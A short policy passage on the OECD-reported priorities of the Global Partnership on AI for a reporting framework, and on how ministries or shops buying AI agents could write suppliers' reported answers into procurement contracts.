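According to the OECD, ministers and heads of delegation in the Global Partnership on AI named wider participation in the framework among their priorities, and also wanted it to be more accessible and useful. This supports collecting reports but does not commit governments to act on them. A ministry could go further by asking bidders for a report when it buys an agent, and a shop could ask its supplier to repeat the relevant answers in their contract. The contract would then bind the supplier to those answers, whether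 or not the OECD had checked them.
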